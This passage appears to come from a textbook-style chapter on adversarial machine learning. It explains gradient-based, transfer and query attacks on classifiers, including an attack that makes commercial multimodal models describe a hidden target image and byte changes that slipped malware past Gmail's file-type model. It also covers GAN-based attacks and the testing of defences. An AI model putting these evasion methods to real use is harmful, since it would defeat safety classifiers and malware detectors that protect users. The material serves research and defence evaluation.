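Szegedy's method was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published six months after the GAN paper, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker moves even the less important pixels by the full ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't. This is the best possible attack if the loss changes linearly over the whole step. For a linear classifier, such as the spam filter, the method is exact. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), a later posting of the 2013 paper by Biggio's group, gives the reason, which is that the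 gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights.

The early experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are almost all black or white, so people can still read a digit after every pixel has changed by 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong and 99% of the altered ones. A neural network trained on all ten digits misread 89.4% of its altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the experiments showed that a single step that takes little computation could be enough to make a model misread an input.

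In a deep network, the gradient computed at the original picture may point the wrong way a short distance from it. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

1. The attacker starts from a random point within the permitted set around the original picture.
2. The program computes the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
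3. It moves every pixel by a small amount, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, or until the loss stops rising.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection puts it back at 0.53. If the sign of the gradient then reverses because other pixels have changed, the pixel goes down to 0.52. The one-step method would have moved it to 0.53 and left it there.

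How much the extra steps matter depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a single step with ε = 0.3, so more steps could lower it by at most another 6.4 points. They also trained a network to resist attacks on small colour pictures, and its accuracy was 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after 20.

An attack that repeatedly follows the gradient still has no guarantee of finding the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height, which led to the conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence about the networks tested, but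 a higher peak could exist where gradients don't lead, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a picture is safe.

### Why a chosen change does more than noise

A linear classifier might take 1,000 numbers as input, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If it gives a picture a score of +1, the conversion used for the spam filter turns that score into a probability of 0.73 for the correct answer.

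The attacker may change each number by 0.2. Lowering a number with a positive weight, or raising one with a negative weight, lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A thousand such changes lower the score by 2, from +1 to −1. The probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, so the classifier now gives the wrong answer.

If the directions are chosen at random instead, each number still moves by 0.2 and still shifts the score by 0.002, but about half of the shifts are upward and half downward, so they nearly cancel. The total shift is typically about 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06, in either direction, which keeps the probability between about 0.72 and 0.74. Reaching the boundary would take a total shift of −1, almost 16 times the typical size. The chance that a random pattern produces a shift that large is less than one in 10⁵⁴.

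Both pictures have changed by the same amount in every position, so they can't be told apart by the size of the change alone. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing the signs of the 1,000 weights. This advantage grows with the number of inputs, n. If the weights are equal in size, the worst change has √n times the effect of a typical random one. That is about 32 times for 1,000 inputs and 388 times for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers.

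Neural networks behave similarly. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified 51% correctly. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the size of the chosen changes that made the network misclassify every digit. Testing a model on noisy pictures is therefore a poor way to judge how well it will withstand an attacker.

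### Attacks without access to the model

Everything so far assumes a white-box attacker, who can compute the model's gradients. The main options for an attacker who can't are to attack a different model and hope the result transfers, or to learn about the real model by sending it inputs.

Szegedy's group discovered transfer by testing the examples made for each network on all the others. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Adding larger random noise to the digits never fooled the smaller network. Digits altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time, so transfer did occur but was unreliable.

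Attacks developed on substitute models have since become much more reliable. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on commercial multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. The attack aims to alter a source picture so that the model describes a different, target picture while a person still sees the original. The substitutes were five open models that turn pictures into lists of numerical features. A program changed the source picture until its features, both for the whole picture and for small patches, resembled the target's in all five models. It took 300 steps of 1/255 and could change each pixel by at most 16/255. At each step it also varied the picture's brightness and colour balance so that the change would not depend on the quirks of one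 model.

In August 2026, they sent 1,000 altered pictures to each of five commercial models and asked for a short description of each. GPT-4o then rated how similar each description was to the same commercial model's description of the target picture, and an attack counted as a success if the rating was at least 0.5. The average success rate was 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The best earlier method averaged 45.2%. GPT-4o evidently doesn't rate descriptions as similar when they aren't, because the weakest earlier methods scored below 1% in a companion test on six slightly older commercial models.

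The size of the permitted change matters a good deal. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three open substitutes against six commercial models and varied the limit:

| Largest change per pixel | Average success |
|---|---|
| 16/255 | 81.4% |
| 12/255 | 67.3% |
| 8/255 | 47.7% |

Preparing one picture took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and the attack sent nothing to the commercial models until the picture was finished. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. If a model misreads the picture at first, further reasoning may only build on the mistake.

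The second option is to search by queries. Suppose the attacker doesn't know the weights of the 1,000-number classifier but can see the probability it returns. Raising one input number by 0.2 moves the probability from 0.7311 to 0.7315 if that number's weight is positive and to 0.7307 if it is negative. After 1,000 trial inputs, one for each number, the attacker knows the sign of every weight and can build the worst change. If the service rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, it returns 0.73 for all of these inputs, and the attacker has to change many numbers at once to learn anything.

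Hiding the probability makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the attacker has a second picture, with a score of −1, which the classifier labels differently. Mixing the two pictures half and half and asking for the label shows which side of the boundary the mixture is on. Ten such halvings produce a picture that still has the original label but scores less than 0.002 above zero. Raising a single number in that picture by 0.2 then flips the label if the number's weight is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so another 1,000 queries reveal the signs of all the weights. Graham-Cumming's experiment with 10,000 copies of one spam message was a cruder search of the same kind.

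A neural network responds differently at different points, so an attacker has to repeat the estimate as the picture changes. Nie and colleagues list methods that use scores, such as Square Attack, and methods that need only labels, such as Boundary Attack. They consider transfer more practical because it relies less on answers from the target. Thousands of near-identical queries cost money and may attract attention. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by starting with transferred pictures and using queries only to fix those that don't fool the target.

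### What real attackers have to preserve

The limit on how much each pixel may change is a convention. It is useful in research because a tiny change cannot turn a cat into a dog, so nobody has to check that the label is still correct. But in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. They sorted attackers by what the altered input has to preserve.

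| What the input must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An appearance indistinguishable from a given original | No compelling example found |
| The content of a given original | A pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera while guards look on |
| A message or function | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
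| Nothing | A face or mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with cropping or a thick border. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there may be no original to compare it with. Even where appearance matters, a per-pixel limit is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet it changes many pixels by far more than 16/255.

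An attacker can change any pixel to another valid colour and still have a picture, but *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that changing one byte of a program may make it crash. Replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads it may leave the program running but useless to the attacker. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out four conditions for attacks on real objects: the attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its meaning or function, it must look plausible, and the change must survive any processing before the model. The last condition applies to pictures too. On 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models, Jia and colleagues found that JPEG compression reduced their attack's success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%, but a filter that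 replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%.

An attacker can also alter malware without breaking it, because a program usually contains bytes that do nothing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used this against Gmail. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and route it to a specialized scanner. If Magika misidentified a malicious PDF, the wrong scanner examined it. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers could compute its gradients.

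Bytes cannot change gradually, so the fast gradient sign method doesn't apply directly. Nasr's group instead used the gradient to list promising replacements for each byte they could change. They tried a random batch of these replacements, kept the one with the lowest loss for the wrong file type, and repeated the process. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they showed that malware could get past the whole detection system this way. After they helped Google strengthen the model, changing 50 bytes fooled it only 20% of the time.

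Counting altered bytes lets researchers compare attacks, but Nasr and colleagues are clear that the count doesn't really limit a criminal. A file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does its damage, and nobody will look at the bytes. Malware writers already encrypt and repack their programs so that every copy looks different.

In the best-known physical experiment, published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern that a program had chosen to work from many distances and angles. A road sign classifier mistook the sign for a speed limit sign in every photograph taken under controlled conditions, and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. The experiment showed that a chosen change can still fool a classifier after it is printed and filmed from different distances by a moving camera. However,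 the classifier was a small research model that was given only images of the sign, and no car acted on its output. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone was likely to commit such a crime. The stickers were plain to see, and an attacker who wanted cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over or cover it with a bag or another sign, without knowing anything about machine learning.

Some evidence suggests that real attackers reason this way. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares research on the subject with practice and points to abundant evidence that attackers subvert learning systems with simple tactics. For systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the earlier paper's observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker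 ever using gradients, though an attacker might succeed without anyone learning how. The Gmail case suggests that gradients become worthwhile when a model's parameters are public and the alternative is to rewrite the malware by hand, but the people who demonstrated the attack had Google's permission.

### Why such inputs exist

People are much harder to fool in this way than models are. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker can often reduce the accuracy of a model that outperforms people on ordinary pictures to that of random guessing. Some pictures made to fool models also mislead people who see them only briefly.

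Szegedy's group first suggested that adversarial examples occupy small "pockets" among ordinary inputs, which random sampling would almost never hit. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) recalls a comparison with fractions, which lie everywhere among the real numbers although a number drawn at random is practically never one. Pockets would explain why random noise has little effect, but not why adversarial examples made for one network also fool another, since the second network should not have its pockets in the same places. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture steadily in the direction given by the gradient's signs, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets.

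Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are locally linear. Developers choose networks that respond to their inputs in nearly straight lines because such networks are easier to train. Near any given picture, the network would then act like the 1,000-number classifier, and many small changes would add up. If networks trained for the same task also learn roughly the same weights, examples that fool one would often fool another. To test this, the researchers gave a linear classifier examples they had made for a neural network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A strongly non-linear model, which responds only near examples it has learned, agreed with the network in 54.3% of such cases. That model also made many mistakes on examples designed to fool it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only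 1.2%.

Later measurements don't support the strict version of this explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at creases, so researchers can count the pieces between two pictures. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its altered version lie on different pieces, with more creases along the attack's direction than along a random one. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, the one-step method produced errors on 63% to 69% of pictures whether the change was limited to 2 or 32 brightness levels. If the network were linear over that range, a change 16 times as large should have caused far more errors. Linearity can't explain the whole effect, but it probably explains why one step works as often as it does, since the gradient's signs need only stay roughly right.

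In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that a classifier learns whatever patterns predict the label, including some, such as faint textures, that are reliable in ordinary pictures but easy to erase or fake. People don't notice these patterns, so a picture looks unchanged after an attacker fakes them. For their main evidence, they altered pictures until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those labels. To a person, every picture in this training set had the wrong label. The new network still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the changes must have contained real information about the labels. This account would also explain transfer, because different networks can learn the same fragile patterns from similar data.

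*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tested part of this account on artificial data in which the researchers had chosen which features were fragile. Networks trained to resist attack dropped exactly those features. With real photographs, researchers have to infer which features are fragile from how models behave, which makes the account harder to refute. The account also leaves out how a network stores these features and why such small changes can activate so many of them.

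A third group of explanations starts from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The √n advantage in the 1,000-number example is one instance. Having many inputs isn't enough, though. Suppose a classifier has ten weights of 0.1 and 990 of zero. Random changes of 0.2 still move its score by 0.06, but the worst possible change moves it by only 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2, too little to turn +1 negative. The attacker's advantage depends on training producing a model that spreads its decision over many weak clues, which high dimension makes possible.

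*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for far more than 1,000 directions that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.03, so each feature interferes slightly with many others. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features at once so that their interference adds up on the feature that decides the answer. This would explain why the attacker's changes to the input often look like noise and have no visible connection with the wrong answer.

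Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. They also found that training a network on attacks reduces superposition, but could not explain why. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* gives a reason that connects their account to that of Ilyas's group: a network that stops using fragile features has fewer features to store, so they overlap less. However, not every attack fits the account of interference between unrelated features. When Nie and colleagues magnified the changes made by their attack, they saw outlines of objects from the target image. Their method searches for features that different models share, which may be why it found meaningful ones.

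Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. Part of the difficulty is that adversarial examples, according to *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023), are solutions to optimization problems for which there is little general theory. The explanations also overlap, since a fragile feature can be a sum of many weak clues to which the network responds almost linearly. An experiment that supports one explanation therefore seldom rules out the others.

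## How a GAN's generator and a real attacker differ

A GAN's generator and an attacker trying to evade an image classifier both start by computing the gradient of a classifier's output with respect to its input. For the generator, that classifier is the discriminator.

The generator and the attacker differ in what they do after the calculation. After the first training step of the small GAN described earlier, the discriminator multiplied each number by 0.175 and converted the result into a probability of being real. An attacker who could submit any number to that discriminator would submit a large one, such as 40, which gets a probability of 0.999. The real values cluster around 4, so 40 is a very poor forgery, but the attacker has finished once the discriminator accepts it.

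If the generator produced 40 during training, the program would give that number to the discriminator in the next step, labelled as artificial. With a paired real value of 4 and the same step size of 0.1, the update would lower the weight w from 0.175 to about −3.7. The discriminator would then reject 40, but it would also reject 4, and later steps would have to correct that.

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs, they warned that adversarial examples suggest GAN training could be inefficient, because a classifier can confidently recognize a class in a picture that has none of the features a person would look for. A generator could therefore fool the discriminator without making anything realistic. An attacker would welcome that result, but a GAN's developer would have wasted effort on training.

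### The two opponents compared

The table compares a generator with an attacker who uses evasion against a model already in service.

| | Generator in a GAN | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective | The developer, who also sets the discriminator's | The attacker |
| What changes | The generator's parameters | Usually one input at a time |
| What limits the moves | The outputs the network is able to produce | What the input must preserve, plus the attacker's time, money and access |
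| Who sees whose gradients | The training program passes the discriminator's gradient to the generator | A white-box attacker computes the model's gradient; others need a substitute model or queries |
| Whether the opponent keeps learning | The discriminator learns throughout training | The model stays the same until its owner retrains it |
| Who decides when to stop | The developer | The attacker |
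| What success leaves behind | A generator whose samples resemble real data | A wrong output that serves the attacker, and an unchanged model |

The developer of a GAN writes both losses and so knows what the generator's updates will favour. A mail provider has to guess what spammers want and how much money and effort it takes them to get it. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity Tasks* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) describes a standard way to handle this uncertainty, called a Bayesian game. The defender lists the types of attacker that might turn up, gives each type a probability, and picks the strategy with the best expected result. That strategy may work poorly if the list leaves out a type of attacker or the probabilities are wrong.

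An update to the generator's parameters affects every sample it makes afterwards, whereas an attacker normally has to run a new search for each picture. Goodfellow compares the generator's training to reinforcement learning, except that the generator receives the gradient of the reward as well as the reward itself, and the reward keeps changing because the discriminator keeps learning. An attacker who can only send queries to a commercial service gets no gradient, and the target mostly stays the same.

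A real attacker may have to keep an altered picture close to the original or keep modified malware working. The generator has neither constraint, and its main one is that the gradient must be able to pass through it. The developer also limits the generator's training, for instance by allowing one generator update for each discriminator update, but nobody can limit a real attacker in this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that a test of a defence should not artificially cap the attacker's computing time. It considers a defence that takes one second to defeat and another that takes ten equally robust.

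A GAN's generator and an attacker also need different rates of success. If a GAN makes one bad picture in a hundred, the developer can throw it away. An attacker may need only one success in a million attempts, so a defender has to show that no permitted attack works. Random testing is unlikely to find such rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker who follows the gradient may find it directly.

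### Which network is the adversary

The 2014 paper calls the discriminator the "adversary" because Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to build the generator and described the game from its side, with the discriminator as its opponent. In computer security, people want to protect the classifier, so the generator is the one that resembles an attacker. The paper's own analogy fits this view, since it compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The 2016 tutorial avoids the confusion by calling both networks adversaries.

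After training a GAN, the developer usually keeps the generator and discards the discriminator, which was there to help improve the generator.

Some developers keep the discriminator and discard the generator. Goodfellow describes this use of GANs for data in which most examples have no labels. To build a classifier for ten kinds of object, for example, the developer gives the discriminator eleven possible answers, the last of which means "artificial". The discriminator can then learn from unlabelled pictures, which the developer knows are real, and from the generator's pictures, which are not. By 2016, GANs of this kind held records on tasks with between 20 and 8,000 labelled examples, where developers typically used 50,000 or more. Which network a paper on GANs calls the "adversary" therefore depends on which one the developer wants to build, and the word implies no hostility.

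### Who moves first

Suppose a filter has time to check either the words in a message or its links, and a spammer has time to disguise only one of them. The message gets through if the spammer disguised the part the filter checks.

| | Spammer disguises words | Spammer disguises links |
|---|---|---|
| Filter checks words | Gets through | Blocked |
| Filter checks links | Blocked | Gets through |

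Every message gets through if the spammer sees the filter's choice first, because the spammer disguises whatever the filter checks. No message gets through if the filter sees the spammer's choice first, and half get through if each side chooses by coin toss without seeing the other's result. Neither side's abilities change across the three cases.

Let V be 1 if the message gets through and 0 if it doesn't. Maximizing V over the spammer's choices and then minimizing over the filter's gives 1, while the opposite order gives 0. If both sides can choose at random, either order gives 1/2.

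The filter has to choose at random, with equal probability, between checking words and checking links. If it checks words 70% of the time and the spammer knows this, the spammer disguises words and gets 70% of messages through. A provider might reasonably check words more often if it believes that most spammers disguise links, but that belief stops being true once spammers notice the policy.

The filter must also toss the coin again for every message. If it keeps the first result, the spammer can learn which part it checks from a single trial message. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* discusses this in terms of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by sending queries. The coin toss meets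 these conditions if it is repeated for each message, but not if the filter keeps the same result for months.

GAN training often resembles the case in which neither side sees the other's choice. With simultaneous updates, which Goodfellow preferred in 2016, the training program computes each network's gradient from the other's current parameters, without accounting for the other's update. Over many steps, however, each network adapts to what the other did last. If the filter and the spammer follow the same rule, they end up in a cycle. Suppose both start with words, so the message gets through. The filter then switches to links, while the spammer, who has just succeeded, stays with words and fails. Next the spammer switches to links and succeeds, so the filter goes back to words, and after four rounds they are where they began. Half the messages get through, as with fair coin tosses, but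 neither side ever settles on a choice. The generator that alternated between cats and dogs also failed to settle.

A GAN's developer controls both networks, so they can also change the order in which the networks move. In unrolled GANs, which Luke Metz and colleagues introduced in 2016, the program calculates how the discriminator would respond over its next few updates before it changes the generator. This brings the discriminator closer to moving last. A full response would take tens of thousands of steps, but according to Goodfellow, ten or fewer noticeably reduced mode collapse in small tests.

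A deployed model is at a disadvantage because its owner has already chosen its parameters and it cannot change them during an attack. Dasgupta and Collins note that researchers therefore usually treat the contest as a sequential game in which the defender moves first, often without knowing that an attacker exists. An attacker who can only query the model takes longer to learn the defender's choices but still moves second.

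### Testing a defence against attackers who know it

When a developer tests a defence on a fixed set of attacks, the attacker in effect moves first, and the results measure how well the defence handles attacks designed for something else. In practice, the attacker moves after the developer. An adaptive attack reproduces this order because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from ICLR 2018, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attackers but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which means that an attacker could not get a useful gradient from the defended model. The researchers still defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

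One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 gives the same row, so the classifier's output does not change and the gradient is zero. The classifier can still make mistakes, and a slightly larger change still alters the row, even though an attacker who needs a gradient seems to have none to use.

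To get round this, Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the classifier's answer and a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A network with the encoding got 50% of pictures right against the original paper's attack, but 0% against BPDA with the same limit on the size of the change. The accuracy of a second version, which had also trained on attacks, fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% of the network that Mądry's group had trained on attacks without any encoding.

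Another defence used randomness, as the spam filter does when it tosses a coin. It resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers had considered it computationally impossible to attack all the possible combinations. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and found changes that worked for nearly all of them, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Randomness helps the spam filter because no single disguise covers both words and links, but it gives little protection when one change can defeat every outcome.

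A developer can look for signs of this fault without designing a new attack. One-step attacks should not outperform many-step attacks, and an attacker without access to the model should not outperform one with full access. If the attacker may change the picture without limit, every attack should succeed. If any of these expectations fails, the test's search probably got stuck. The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not fault were both forms of adversarial training.

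The share of proposed defences that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), they defeated all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended model.

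The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had worked against an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, so they conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But they chose them before knowing the outcomes and reported every case. They sent their findings to all the designers, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

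In 2025, researchers found the same weakness in defences for language models, most of which failed against attackers who adapted to them.

A discriminator learns, but it pushes the generator towards realistic samples and updates on a schedule the developer has chosen. This process isn't a search for the weakness of a particular defence, so a discriminator is not a substitute for this kind of test.

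### GAN techniques outside ordinary GAN training

Attackers and defenders have both used parts of GANs, so we can check whether the difference between a generator and an attacker lies in the network design.

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) describes MalGAN, a system designed to get malware past a detector whose workings the attacker doesn't know. MalGAN represents each program as a list of 160 ones and zeros, one for each system function that the program might call. The generator takes the list for a piece of malware, together with ten random numbers, and chooses functions to add. It never removes any, since that might break the malware.

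MalGAN replaces a GAN's discriminator with a "substitute detector", which learns from different labels. A discriminator learns from true labels, so everything the generator makes is labeled artificial, however convincing it is. The substitute detector's labels come from the outside detector. If the outside detector passes a piece of altered malware as harmless, the substitute learns to pass it too. The substitute therefore opposes the generator only by imitating the outside detector, and Hu and Tan say that the two networks "work together" to attack that detector. Their real opponent is the antivirus company, which unknowingly supplies the labels.

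On test programs, six types of detector caught between 92% and 96% of the original malware but no more than 0.2% of the altered versions. When the attacker and the antivirus company had trained on different programs, the detectors caught at most 2.1% of the altered versions. Hu and Tan then had the two sides take turns retraining. A detector retrained on MalGAN's output caught all of it, but after MalGAN retrained against that detector, the detector caught none. Repeating this ten times gave the same result. As in the game with words and links, whichever side retrained last won completely. MalGAN needed only one pass through its data to evade each new detector, whereas an antivirus company has to collect and label new samples before it can retrain.

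These figures probably overstate how well a real attacker would do. The experiments altered lists of functions rather than working programs, and they assumed that the attacker knew which functions the detector checked and could get its verdict on as many programs as needed.

AdvGAN, an attack on image classifiers, is closer to an ordinary GAN because it has a true discriminator. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator that takes a picture and returns a change to add to it. Its loss has three parts:

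L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

L_adv is low when the target classifier gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants. L_GAN is the usual GAN value function, with a discriminator that compares altered pictures with originals, and L_hinge penalizes changes above a chosen size. The weights α and β balance the three terms. The discriminator again helps the attacker, here by pushing the generator to make natural-looking pictures. The target classifier's only role in training is as the model that the generator learns to fool.

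The discriminator also improved the attack. On handwritten digits, with each pixel changing by at most 0.3, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with all three parts of the loss and 91.1% without the discriminator. Once trained, the generator produced 1,000 altered pictures in less than a hundredth of a second. A standard attack that searched for each change separately took over three hours, though this comparison excludes the generator's training time. Xiao and colleagues call the method "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the target model only while training the generator.

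An attacker who can only query a target can train a copy of it from its outputs, then train the generator against the copy. In one experiment, attacks on a digit classifier succeeded 30.7% of the time when the copy had learned only from ordinary pictures, and 93.4% of the time when it kept learning from the target's outputs on the generator's latest pictures. The attacker thus benefits from the same arrangement that makes GAN training work, in which the second network keeps up with the generator.

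AdvGAN was much less effective against the network that Mądry's group had trained to resist attacks. That network still classified 88.93% of the altered digits correctly. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that AdvGAN's good results against other defended models may not extend to a broader range of attacks and defences.

AdvGAN can be used to attack a model, but Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers could also use it to speed up adversarial training. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in which the classifier to be protected replaces the discriminator and learns to resist a generator of adversarial examples.

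*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses the generator of a GAN trained on ordinary pictures to defend a classifier. When a picture x arrives, the program searches for the noise value z whose generated picture G(z) is closest to x, as measured by ||G(z) − x||². It starts from several random values of z, runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps from each, and gives the classifier the best G(z) in place of x. Since the generator has only learned to make ordinary pictures, Samangouei and colleagues expected the attacker's changes to disappear in the reconstruction. They also expected the search to make white-box attacks harder, because the attacker would have to compute a gradient through all of its steps.

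Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN, one of their nine defences, on handwritten digits. By searching over z, they found that the generator itself could produce adversarial examples, which closely resembled a given real digit but which the classifier misread. The changes were less than 1.5 times as large as those needed without the defence. A perfect reconstruction would have passed such a digit to the classifier unchanged.

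Defense-GAN was partly protected by its imperfect reconstruction. Its search tended to end at a slightly different digit, which the classifier often read correctly. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and brought the accuracy down to 55%, and this was the one defence they counted as only partly defeated. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reported a stronger attack in a version revised in July 2019. The attack used the defender's own generator to search for realistic artificial digits that the classifier would still misread, on average, after random noise was added, so that a small reconstruction error would not restore the correct reading. Accuracy fell to 3% under the same limit on the change, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. The original claim, according to Jalal and colleagues, was 96%.

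The hardest case to classify comes from collaborative or federated learning, in which several participants train one model without sharing their data. Each participant trains a copy on their own device and sends some of the resulting parameters, or changes to them, to a central server. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes how one participant could use a GAN to learn what another's data look like.

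Suppose the victim has pictures of 3s and 1s, and the attacker has only 1s. Everyone knows the names of the classes, but the attacker does not know what the victim's first class contains. The attack repeats these steps:

1. The victim trains on the 3s and 1s and uploads parameters.
2. The attacker downloads them and uses a copy of the shared model as a discriminator.
3. The attacker trains a generator to make pictures that this discriminator assigns to the victim's first class.
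4. The attacker gives those pictures a false label, as if they belonged to another class, trains on them, and uploads the result.

The false label in the last step makes the shared model confuse the victim's 3s with the attacker's imitations. The victim's next round of training has to separate them again, which puts more detail about the 3s into the shared parameters. The attacker's generator then uses that detail to make better imitations.

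The generator recovers typical members of a class rather than particular pictures. Hitaj and colleagues accept that generic medical records might tell the attacker nothing of interest, but if the class consists of photographs of one person, a typical member looks like that person. In their example, the reconstructed face closely resembles the original. Adding noise to the parameters to hide individual records does not stop the attack, which works as long as the shared model learns to recognize the class.

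Nearly everything in the generator column of the first table applies to this attack. The discriminator keeps learning, the generator receives its gradients, and a successful attack produces a generator that imitates real data. The generator is even trained to match the distribution of the victim's pictures, as it would be in an ordinary GAN. But the victim never agreed to the attack, cannot see the generator's loss, and can stop the generator only by leaving the project.

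The adversary in a GAN differs from a real attacker in who controls its objective, and in particular whether the people responsible for a model can change what its opponent is optimizing or switch the opponent off. The design of the networks doesn't distinguish the two, since a generator serves the attacker in MalGAN and the defender in Defense-GAN, and the attack on shared training uses something very close to a standard GAN. The loss function doesn't distinguish them either, since AdvGAN's is the same whoever runs it. A developer who runs AdvGAN against their own classifier has this control, which makes it safe to use in training, but the classifier is then trained only against the attacks the developer thought to include.

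## Simulated attackers that developers use in training

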